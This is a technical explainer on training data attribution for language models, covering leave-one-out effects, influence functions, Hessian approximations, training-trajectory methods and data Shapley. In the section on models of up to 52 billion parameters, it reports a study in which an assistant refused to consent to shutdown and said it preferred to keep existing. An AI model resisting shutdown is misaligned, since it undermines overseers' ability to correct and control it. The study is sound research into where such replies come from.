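# Estimating which training documents shape a large language model's behaviour

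## What does it mean for a training document to shape a model's behaviour?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, and even its developers can rarely tell which documents influenced a given answer. Training data attribution, or attribution for short, estimates how much particular training documents contributed to a particular model behaviour.

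Authors and publishers want a share of what models earn, and dividing that money requires an estimate of how much each contributed. Developers who find a model deceiving its users or giving dangerous advice also want to know which training data led to the behaviour and whether different data would have prevented it.

A simpler, less dramatic example is a model that answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital of Poland. It is easy to imagine documents that might have taught it this. It is harder to determine which ones did, and the answer depends on what we mean by "taught".

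### How a document enters a model

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For the text "The capital of Poland is", they determine a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The *loss* measures how far off the prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Warsaw", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The loss on a whole document is the average over its tokens.

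Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss. For each small batch of documents, the training software computes the *gradient*, the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A document affects the model only through these small changes. The finished model contains no record of which documents changed which parameters, and later batches have changed the same parameters many times.

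Developers can keep a *checkpoint*, a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restart training from checkpoints with altered documents. They also point out that a training "document" may not be the page its author wrote, since developers cut long texts and join short ones to fill a fixed-length window.

Training comes in stages. *Pretraining* runs the procedure over general text, which amounts to trillions of words for the most capable models. Frontier coding models then go through *midtraining* on long, task-like material, with hundreds of billions of tokens of it according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). *Post-training* turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is more training on example conversations. In the recipe for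 the Tamil model *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), only the assistant's replies count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not to predict what users ask. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies and pushes the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes those that score well more likely. Developers differ on the order of these last two steps. Of two open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B had preference optimization before reinforcement learning and Apertus 1.5 8B had it after.

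So several stages of training probably contributed to the answer "Warsaw". Pretraining would have supplied the link between the city and the country. Post-training taught the model to reply with it, whereas a raw pretrained model might continue with another quiz question, such as "What is the capital of Hungary?" In reinforcement learning, the model learns partly from text it generated itself, which has no outside author. Researchers can check these contributions only where a developer opens the whole training process, as with the checkpoints and data mixtures that accompany the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Commercial services do not even disclose their training data, as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*.

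### Turning a behaviour into a number

Any attribution requires choosing a behaviour, a training unit and a measure of influence, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) organises the field by these choices. The unit can be a token, a document, a group of documents or a whole domain such as news. The behaviour must be expressed as a number that can be measured on the model, and this number is called the *query*.

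Most work measures behaviour by the loss on one output, which in the running example is $-\log p(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{The capital of Poland is})$. This loss is simple to compute, but it combines everything that makes "Warsaw" likely here: knowledge about Poland, the tendency to put a city after "the capital is", and the frequency of the word.

The difference between two outputs makes a more specific query. With $\log p(\text{Warsaw}) - \log p(\text{Kraków})$, a document that only makes Polish cities more likely drops out, because it raises both terms. Using a difference sometimes changes the result. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ranked training sentences with and without the contrast and got fairly similar lists for facts. For reflexive pronouns, the correct sentence alone was not enough, and they needed the contrast ("the boy hurt himself" against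 "the boy hurt herself").

A query can also be a rate over many prompts, such as the share of fifty phrasings of the question that get the reply "Warsaw". Studying unsafe behaviour usually requires a rate, because a single bad reply may be an accident. Nadkarni and colleagues, for example, measure gender bias by how much more accurately a model works out whom a pronoun refers to when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession than when it does not. A rate jumps when an answer flips and is otherwise flat, so methods that rely on gradients need a smoother measure, often an average loss.

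Loss is an imperfect substitute for behaviour because it can change when the meaning of the output does not. If a retrained model replies "It's Warsaw" instead of "Warsaw", the loss on the original one-word reply may have risen a good deal, but the reader learns the same thing. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) identify this shortcoming and propose testing whether the meaning of the output changes instead. Attribution methods at the time used the loss.

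### Removing one document, removing many, adding one

"Contributed" has a counterfactual sense here: how would the query have come out had developers trained the model on different data? Write $D$ for the training data, $\theta_D$ for the parameters that training on it produces, and $f$ for the query. The *leave-one-out effect* of a document $z$ is

$$f(\theta_{D \setminus z}) - f(\theta_D),$$

the change in the query after someone removes $z$ and retrains. If $f$ is the loss on "Warsaw", a positive value means the document was helping. Put a set of documents $S$ in place of $z$ and the formula gives the *group effect*. The effect of adding a new document is $f(\theta_{D \cup z}) - f(\theta_D)$.

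The effect of removing a group of documents can be very different from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose a thousand training documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. Removing any one of them barely changes that probability, so each has a leave-one-out effect of about zero. Removing all thousand might lower the probability to 0.3, which raises the loss from 0.05 to 1.2.

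The sum of the leave-one-out effects can also exceed the group effect. Suppose one document states only that the Polish parliament sits in the largest city of Mazovia, another states only that this city is Warsaw, and the model needs both to produce the answer. Removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to twice the group effect. Many methods still add up the scores of single documents. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), this additivity results from the linear approximation in influence functions, the best-known way of estimating these effects without retraining, and does not hold when the model is actually retrained.

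The effect of adding a document is a different question, because it depends on what the model has already learned. A model that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 has little to gain from a 1,001st statement of the fact, while a model trained on hardly any text about Poland may gain a lot. The effect also depends on when the document is added. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studies a model with 8 billion parameters, which would take too much compute to retrain repeatedly. It instead uses a "tail-patch" step, which trains the finished model for one more step on a single document and measures the change in the probability of the answer. This takes little compute and is a real intervention, but it measures the document's effect on the finished model, which may be quite different from its effect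 when it came up in training many thousands of steps earlier.

True leave-one-out effects are laborious to measure, even on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure them for 50 documents and a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. The experiment had 51 setups, one with the full data and 50 with one document missing, and repeated each 50 times because training runs vary by chance.

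Nadkarni and colleagues tried both removing and adding documents for facts like the one about Warsaw. They took early checkpoints of the open OLMo 2 models, picked facts that the models learned within a short stretch of training, and reran that stretch with altered documents. Replacing every document that named both halves of a fact (Warsaw and Poland, say) lowered accuracy, but left it 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped altogether only when they replaced every document that named either half, which was 17% to 44% of the documents in the stretch. Moving documents with both names into an earlier stretch raised accuracy there, but not to 100%. Some of the remaining accuracy after the removals may have come from text from before the stretch, which they didn't change.

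They still call the documents with both names a cause, which is reasonable. They count a property of the data as a cause if changing it under controlled conditions measurably changes the behaviour, even if there are other causes and removing it would not eliminate the behaviour.

Which effect to measure depends on the purpose. A royalty scheme based on leave-one-out effects would pay almost nothing to any of the thousand authors who wrote that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, even though the model clearly depends on them collectively. Someone diagnosing an unsafe behaviour cares less about any single document than about the group effect, which is whether removing a whole set of documents would also remove the behaviour.

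### Stating, resembling and causing

The obvious way to look for the documents behind "Warsaw" is to search for those that state the fact, or for those that look like the question and its answer. Neither relation is the causal one. Part of the confusion is verbal, since researchers use "attribution" both for citing support and for tracing causes. Worledge and colleagues separate the two as *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that back up an output, and *contributive* attribution, which finds training sources that brought it about. A corroborating source need not be in the training data at all, and it corroborates the same sentence equally well whichever model wrote it. Some imagined documents show how the relations cross:

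| Document | States the fact? | Resembles question and answer? | Could it have caused the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a thousand training pages with "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" | Yes | Yes | Hardly by itself; strongly along with the rest |
| A training page with "The capital of Peru is Lima" | No | Yes, in form | Yes, by teaching that a city name follows such words |
| A training page of railway times that keeps repeating "Warsaw" | No | Barely | Yes, by making "Warsaw" a likelier word |
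| An encyclopedia entry on Poland, written after training ended | Yes | Yes | No |

Experiments support this account. Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of several thousand facts, using BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25 ranked a sentence stating the fact in its top ten for 77% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 50%. But a tail-patch step on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for those BM25 retrieved and 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

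That comparison favours TrackStar somewhat, because a tail-patch step is a gradient step on the finished model, close to what TrackStar computes. Retraining is a stricter test, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran it on 50 facts that a small model had learned in fine-tuning. They removed all 11,522 training examples labelled as stating any of those facts and trained the model again. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by only 9 points, from about 86%. When they instead removed the same number of examples chosen by their best gradient-based ranking, accuracy fell by 46 points, though that set contained only 28% of the labelled examples.

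The labels in this dataset come from automatic matching, so some unlabelled examples may state the facts as well. Accuracy also fell on other facts of the same type, by about 14 points. In terms of the running example, the ranking had picked out text that teaches how to answer questions about capitals in general, along with text about Warsaw.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that, for a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten sentences scored as most influential for each fact named both halves of the fact, while 66% named just one. They also trained a second model without the sentences that supported the facts under study, and some answers improved. For instance, the full model got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, but with "Warsaw" filtered out, the model could correctly answer "Prague". They attributed this to interference between rival answers. If so, sentences about Poland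 helped cause a mistake about the Czech Republic without stating anything about that country.

A high score is only an estimate of a causal effect. When Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to find where their model had learned that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top-ranked passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games, which they class as noise.

Many behaviours do not correspond to a statement that one could search for. A model can read "the developer" as a man even if no document asserts that developers are men. Nadkarni and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by swapping the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, whether or not the pronoun referred to the person with the job. After retraining, the gap in accuracy shrank.

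## How do influence functions estimate a document's effect without retraining?

Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model, usually in tiny datasets (one 1980 study had 24 data points and 10 parameters). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks. It changes a document's training weight by a tiny amount, rather than deleting the document, and calculates which way the best parameters would start to move.

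### From a small reweighting to a score

Training tries to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training documents,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

If training succeeds, the parameters $\hat\theta$ sit at the lowest point of the average loss $R$. The gradient of $R$ is zero there, since no small change to the parameters would lower the loss further. If one document $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, training would minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead, and the lowest point would shift by some small amount $\Delta$.

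At the new lowest point the gradient must again be zero. After a small move, the gradient of $R$ is no longer zero but about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix describing how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. The extra weight contributes $\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. The two have to cancel:

$$H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

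Each document has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. That gives the estimated move in the parameters. To find out what the move does to the query $f$, take its dot product with the gradient of $f$:

$$f(\theta_{D \setminus z}) - f(\theta_D) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The left side is the leave-one-out effect. If $f$ is the loss on "Warsaw", a positive value again means that the document was helping. Signs differ between papers because Koh and Liang's formula measures the effect of adding weight, and others, for example Sindlinger and colleagues, flip its sign to measure removal. Most papers also drop the $1/n$, which doesn't affect rankings because it is the same for every document.

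The formula is a linear approximation, so adding a second copy of a document has exactly the opposite estimated effect to removing the first, although the actual effects of retraining may not be exact opposites.

The document gradient $\nabla L(z)$ determines the direction and size of the parameter change that training on the document would cause. A document that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, and therefore a score near zero, whatever its topic. The query gradient $\nabla f$ identifies the parameter changes that would alter the answer. A document with a large gradient can still score zero if training on it would change only parameters that are irrelevant to "Warsaw".

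The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ accounts for all the other documents. If moving the parameters in some direction would quickly raise the loss on many of them, removing $z$ hardly shifts the parameters in that direction. If few other documents depend on that direction, removing $z$ can shift the parameters much further. Koh and Liang illustrate this with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s made the classifier less likely to recognise a new 7, because they looked so unlike it. Without the inverse Hessian, the estimate missed this, and every training 7 appeared to help while every training 1 appeared to hurt.

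Inverting the Hessian requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, and for neural networks it doesn't. A large model has many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so that dividing by the curvature gives an enormous number. Developers also stop training before the parameters reach a lowest point, and the loss may then curve downwards in places, which would flip the sign of the score. Koh and Liang's remedy is *damping*: they add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. The usual influence score is therefore

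$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Adding the damping term $\lambda$ has the same effect as penalising the model for moving away from its current parameters. The score therefore estimates how the model would respond to the change under that penalty, rather than where full retraining would end up. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accept this as the target. They compare their scores with how a model changes when it adjusts to one document while a penalty keeps both its parameters and its outputs on other text close to what they were.

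### A model with two parameters

Take a model with only two parameters. Many training documents depend on the first, and the loss curves steeply along it, with a curvature of 10. Few depend on the second, where the curvature is 0.1. The Hessian is then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the query gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, so the answer is ten times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second. Document A has gradient $(1, 0)$ and document B has gradient $(0, 0.1)$.

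The plain dot product of the gradients is 1 for A and 0.01 for B, so by that measure A matters a hundred times as much. But the inverse Hessian divides A's gradient by 10 and B's by 0.1. Up to the factor $1/n$, removing A would move the first parameter by 0.1, and removing B would move the second by 1. The query is a tenth as sensitive to the second parameter as to the first, so the two documents have equal estimated influence.

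| | Document A | Document B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, no Hessian | 1 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |
| Score, no damping | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 to 1 |
| Score, damping 0.01 | 0.0999 | 0.0909 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Score, damping 1 | 0.0909 | 0.00909 | 10 to 1 |
| Score, damping 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 | 99 to 1 |

Damping of 1 raises the curvatures to 11 and 1.1. The first changes little, but the second grows elevenfold, so B loses most of its score. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, a direction with curvature $h$ keeps a share $h/(h+\lambda)$ of its undamped contribution, where $\lambda$ is the damping. A therefore keeps 91% of its score and B keeps 9%. Under very heavy damping, the Hessian has almost no effect on the relative scores, and their ratio returns to that of the plain dot products.

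If someone split a payment between the two authors in proportion to these scores, A would get half without damping and 91% with damping of 1. The data provide no basis for choosing between these damping values. Deng and colleagues note in their survey that damping is hard to tune without a ground truth. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. By that rule, the damping in this example would be about 0.5, and A's score would be about six times B's.

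### Handling a Hessian too large to write down

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 64 billion billion entries. No computer can store that many, let alone invert the matrix.

Koh and Liang avoid building the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ by computing the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ directly. This product is a vector with one number per parameter. They compute it once per query, then take its dot product with each document's gradient. To compute it, they start from the query gradient and refine it over many small steps. Each step uses the curvature on a randomly chosen training example and takes about as much compute as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and the process has to start over for each new query.

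The crudest shortcut, shown in the first row of the table, leaves out the Hessian and scores each document by how similar its gradient is to the query's. Grosse and colleagues tried this on an 810-million-parameter language model and could see no connection between the top-ranked passages and the query. When they included curvature, the top passages clearly shared words with the query.

Most methods for large models take a middle course and approximate the Hessian. They usually begin by swapping it for the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed in straight lines with the parameters. That version never curves downwards. For language models it also equals a quantity that software can estimate from gradients alone, the Fisher information matrix. (The gradients must come from tokens that the model itself predicts, not from the tokens in the training text.)

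*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) then uses the network's layered structure to simplify the Hessian. Each weight in a layer connects one input to one output, and its gradient on a single token is the input's value multiplied by the gradient at the output. K-FAC assumes that different layers don't interact, so each layer gets its own block of the Hessian. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, which lets each block split into two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other describing how the output gradients vary together.

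A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC instead stores only two matrices with a million entries each, and inverting those two is enough to invert the block.

*EK-FAC* keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data, which takes another million numbers for the layer in this example. For language models, this partly corrects an error in K-FAC, which treats the tokens of a passage as independent even though they share a topic and a grammar. It also makes damping easy, because one can add $\lambda$ to each measured curvature. The correction may not matter much for attribution, though, since Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from it on their small models and used plain K-FAC.

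A separate family of methods shortens the gradients themselves. Multiply each gradient by a matrix $P$ that turns billions of numbers into a few thousand, and do the rest of the calculation on the short versions:

$$(P\nabla f)^\top (PHP^\top)^{-1} (P\nabla L).$$

The compressed Hessian is small enough to invert directly. The software can also store each document's compressed gradient once and search the stored gradients for each new query.

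*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar formula differently. It treats the trained network's output as a linear function of its parameters, so that the network behaves like logistic regression, a simple statistical model for choosing between two classes, with each example described by its gradient. Statisticians have had a good approximation for the effect of leaving out one data point in logistic regression since the early 1980s. TRAK randomly compresses the gradients, which roughly preserves their dot products, then applies this approximation and combines the results from several trained models. One factor in the formula is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong class, so examples it already classifies correctly with high confidence get little weight.

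Compression can itself take a lot of memory if the software first computes the full gradient. Choe and colleagues calculate that shortening the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a matrix $P$ of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, avoids this by using the same structure as K-FAC. It compresses a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately before multiplying them together, so the software never holds the full gradient in memory and the compression matrices take up about one gigabyte.

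Grosse and colleagues doubted that so much could be discarded safely. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian evens out the directions, so that most of them count about equally, and keeping only a few thousand out of billions could then lose a lot. Choe and colleagues answer that damping already discards most of what flat directions contribute. In the two-parameter example, compressing the model to its first parameter would cut B's score from 9% of its undamped value to zero, a smaller loss than damping had already caused. The disagreement seems to be about how many directions in a real model have a curvature well above the damping, and that number will depend on the model and on the value of $\lambda$.

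Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, applies gradient compression to the pretraining data itself. It builds an index of compressed gradients and then estimates the Hessian in a single pass over the data. It can score every candidate passage against a query without a keyword search to narrow the candidates first. The researchers used it on models trained on 365 million short documents and passages from the web. After correcting for curvature, TrackStar rescales every gradient to the same length so that a few passages with huge gradients don't dominate every ranking. A score therefore shows how closely the direction of a document's influence matches the query, but not how strong that influence is, which matters if the scores are used to decide payments.

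### Following the training run

All these methods use only the finished model. They assume that training reached a minimum of the loss, and they ignore when each document appeared in training. An alternative is to track a document's effect throughout training.

In the simplest kind of training, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate $\eta$. Suppose the model saw document $z$ at step $s$. Had the document been missing from that step, the parameters afterwards would have differed by about $\eta_s \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$. The next step acts on this difference. Where the loss curves steeply, a model that is slightly off course has a larger gradient pulling it back, and the difference shrinks. Each later step $t$ multiplies it by $(I - \eta_t H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the documents in that step. At the end of the run,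 after step $T-1$, the effect on the query is about

$$\eta_s\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

*SGD-influence*, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the effect of omitting a document from a single training step while keeping everything else the same, including the order of the data. This is a narrower counterfactual than the leave-one-out effect.

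The product's effect can be seen in the two-parameter model. With a learning rate of 0.05, each later step halves any difference in the first parameter ($1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$) and keeps 99.5% of any difference in the second. If the model sees A and B in the same step, A's effect on the query is 100 times B's immediately afterwards. The two effects are about equal after seven more steps, and after ten, B's is almost ten times A's, because training on the rest of the data has nearly erased A's effect.

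If a document contributes at every step of a long run near a lowest point, its surviving effects in a direction with curvature $h$ add up to $\eta + \eta(1-\eta h) + \eta(1-\eta h)^2 + \dots = 1/h$, which is the factor in the inverse Hessian from the earlier formula. In a short run the sum stops early and falls furthest short of $1/h$ in flat directions. Damping has a similar effect.

*TracIn*, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, is a simpler method. At each of a few saved checkpoints, it multiplies the dot product of the document and query gradients by the learning rate, then adds up the results. This measures how much a step on the document would have changed the model's loss on the query at the time, but not how later training affected that change. In the example, A's hundredfold lead would remain regardless of later training.

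*SOURCE* (Bae and colleagues, 2024) approximates the effect of the later steps by dividing the run into a few stretches and treating the gradients and curvature as constant on average within each. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the entire recorded run to get the exact derivative of the query with respect to every document's weight. Even an exact derivative describes only a tiny change in weight, so the effect of removing a document altogether can still differ from the estimate. Sindlinger and colleagues expected both methods to come closer to the leave-one-out effect than the ones they tested, but did not test them because they are hard to apply to many queries.

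A more basic mismatch is that hardly anyone trains language models with plain SGD. The standard method, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. Removing a document changes those averages too, which affects later steps in ways the product above leaves out. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence. It removes the document's gradient before AdamW processes it, then tracks how this changes the parameters and both running averages together. Its scores agreed better with the effects of actually removing documents in all four settings tested, the largest of which was fine-tuning a model with about a billion parameters.

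### Training on the output instead

The influence formula gives the same value if the document and the query are swapped, because the Hessian is symmetric. One could therefore train the model a little on its own output and measure how its loss on each training document changes.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the trained model. The method updates one copy with ten small steps that make a generated text more likely, and the other with ten that make it less likely. Each step divides the gradient by a rough estimate of the curvature, one number per parameter, which keeps the model from forgetting unrelated text. The method then computes the loss on every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages by the size of the difference.

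For a single tiny step, this difference is proportional to an ordinary influence score with a very simple Hessian. Taking ten steps can capture some of the nonlinear effects that a linear formula misses. The method needs only the training passages' losses, not their gradients, but it has to recompute those losses for each new query. It also ignores the sign of the difference, so a passage that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

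They tested it on two small GPT-2-style models. One was trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts, and the queries were statements it generated about a given subject. The other was trained on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books, and the aim was to trace the style of a continuation. Using both directions gave better results than using either alone, as measured by a tail-patch step on the top-ranked passages.

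### Top-ranked passages in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, then used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They studied particular replies, many of which came from an early Anthropic assistant. For each reply, they ranked 512-token pretraining passages by how much an extra copy of the passage would raise the reply's log-probability.

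Computing a gradient for every passage in the pretraining data would have taken about as much compute as pretraining. The study first used a keyword filter to select 10,000 candidates per query, but this favoured passages that shared words with the query and could miss more abstract connections. For most of its searches, the study instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, and scored each one against many queries at once to avoid recomputing its gradient for every query.

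In one query, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would rather go on existing and learning. For the smallest model, the top passages were unrelated to the subject. One about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about an Israeli coalition government shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, wants its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, names survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs as the common themes.

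Other queries followed the same pattern:

| Query | A leading passage at 810 million parameters | A leading passage at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem about a girl selling clips | Court case about clips on an elevator cable | Worked arithmetic about numbers of friends |
| Plan for making many paperclips, "like a superintelligent" agent | The word "paper" over and over | Article on the risks of self-aware AI |
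| Spoof about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Blog post on the band Nickelback | Satire about Brexit in the Scottish islands |
| Name of the usual measure of inflation | Textbook page naming the Consumer Price Index | Study notes naming the Consumer Price Index |

As the last row shows, the difference mostly disappeared for simple facts, where even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. The query's language also mattered less in the larger models. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten English passages that ranked highest for the original. Those passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with each increase in model size.

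These examples are somewhat cleaner than the raw rankings. Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and they did not know whether the influence was an error or a real effect. For some queries they also printed the second, third or fourth passage because it was more interesting. However, they also paid workers who were told nothing about the experiment to summarise the top passages for seven queries, and the workers found most of the passages relevant.

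No single passage accounted for a reply. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of the passage makes the whole reply about 2.7 times as likely, and a score of 0.1 would mean about 10% more likely. Across eight queries on the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. Even so, the top 1% of passages in the 22-billion-parameter model held between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the query. The method was also tested on famous quotations to see whether it could detect copying. When the query was a line from the Gettysburg Address or the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top passages contained the same words.

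Word order had a surprising effect on influence scores. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this, Grosse and colleagues invented a President of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and scored sentences about him. Reworded sentences stayed influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the score was much lower, and deleting the part about the presidency did not lower it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, and the model had apparently learned nothing from these sentences about who held the office. They add that influence functions describe small changes around the finished model, and that full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact in ways the scores miss.

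The scores also apply to a different model from the one that wrote the replies. The assistant was larger than any of the four models and had been fine-tuned, while the study covered only pretraining. At best, the rankings show how the assistant became able to give such replies, not why it gave them.

Grosse and colleagues used the influence rankings to ask why an assistant would talk as if it feared being switched off. It might be imitating stories and articles about such machines, or it might have worked out that it cannot reach its goals if someone turns it off. The top passages were mostly science fiction and essays on AI risk, with no examples of complex planning. They took this as support for imitation, but only weak evidence against planning. If a model had learned to plan from a great many examples, each one would have had very little influence, and none would have appeared near the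 top.

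## How does data Shapley share credit among documents that overlap?

Influence functions estimate what would change if one document were removed, which is very little when other documents contain the same information. Data Shapley also measures what the document adds to smaller collections, including ones without its near-copies. It is based on the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort.

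### Averaging over every order

Suppose a developer can train on three sources. A and B are duplicates, worth 6 whether the developer uses one or both, and C adds 4 to any collection, so all three are worth 10. Removing either A or B alone loses nothing because the other is still there. Removing C loses 4. The leave-one-out effects therefore account for only 4 of the 10.

To find the Shapley values, let the sources join one at a time, credit each with whatever it adds on arrival, and average over all six possible orders:

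| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

For a set $D$ of $n$ documents, let $v(S)$ be the value of training on the subset $S$. The Shapley value of document $z$ is

$$\phi_z = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup z) - v(S)\big].$$

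The bracket is what $z$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the documents in $S$ arrive before $z$. In the example, A arrives first in a third of the orders, and after C but before B in a sixth. It adds 6 in both cases and nothing when B arrives before it, so its value is $6/3 + 6/6 = 3$.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four of these axioms. A document that adds nothing to any collection scores zero (*null player*). Two documents that add the same amount to every collection get equal scores (*symmetry*). If the value is a sum, such as a total over many test prompts, a document's score is the sum of its scores for the individual terms (*linearity*). The scores of all the documents add up to the value of the whole collection (*efficiency*).

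Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the rule to training data and called the result data Shapley. Leave-one-out satisfies the first three axioms and fails only efficiency, although their paper, which lists only those three, says that it violates them. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, count leave-one-out among the *semivalues*, the rules that satisfy every axiom except possibly efficiency. The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer Shapley to leave-one-out only if the scores need to add up to the whole. That seems essential for dividing a payment, but much less important for ranking documents.

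The difference matters for a web corpus, where popular facts and passages appear in many copies. With the rest of the corpus held fixed, the thousand documents stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland together lowered the loss on "Warsaw" by 1.15. If they are interchangeable, symmetry and efficiency alone determine their Shapley scores, and each document gets a thousandth of that reduction, while its leave-one-out effect is about zero.

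### Agreeing on what counts as value

Ghorbani and Zou stress that a document's value depends on the other training data, the learning algorithm and the measure of performance. To trace a particular behaviour, one would take $v(S)$ to be the query, measured on a model trained on $S$. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a model's confidence in a single prediction.

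The axioms ensure that the scores divide $v$ consistently, but they don't help anyone choose $v$. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, show how much discretion this leaves the valuer. The formula requires a value even for tiny training sets, on which the normal training procedure may not work. For example, a standard regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, so the valuer has to decide what value to assign to such a collection. OpenDataVal, a data valuation package, ignores collections of fewer than five data points by default.

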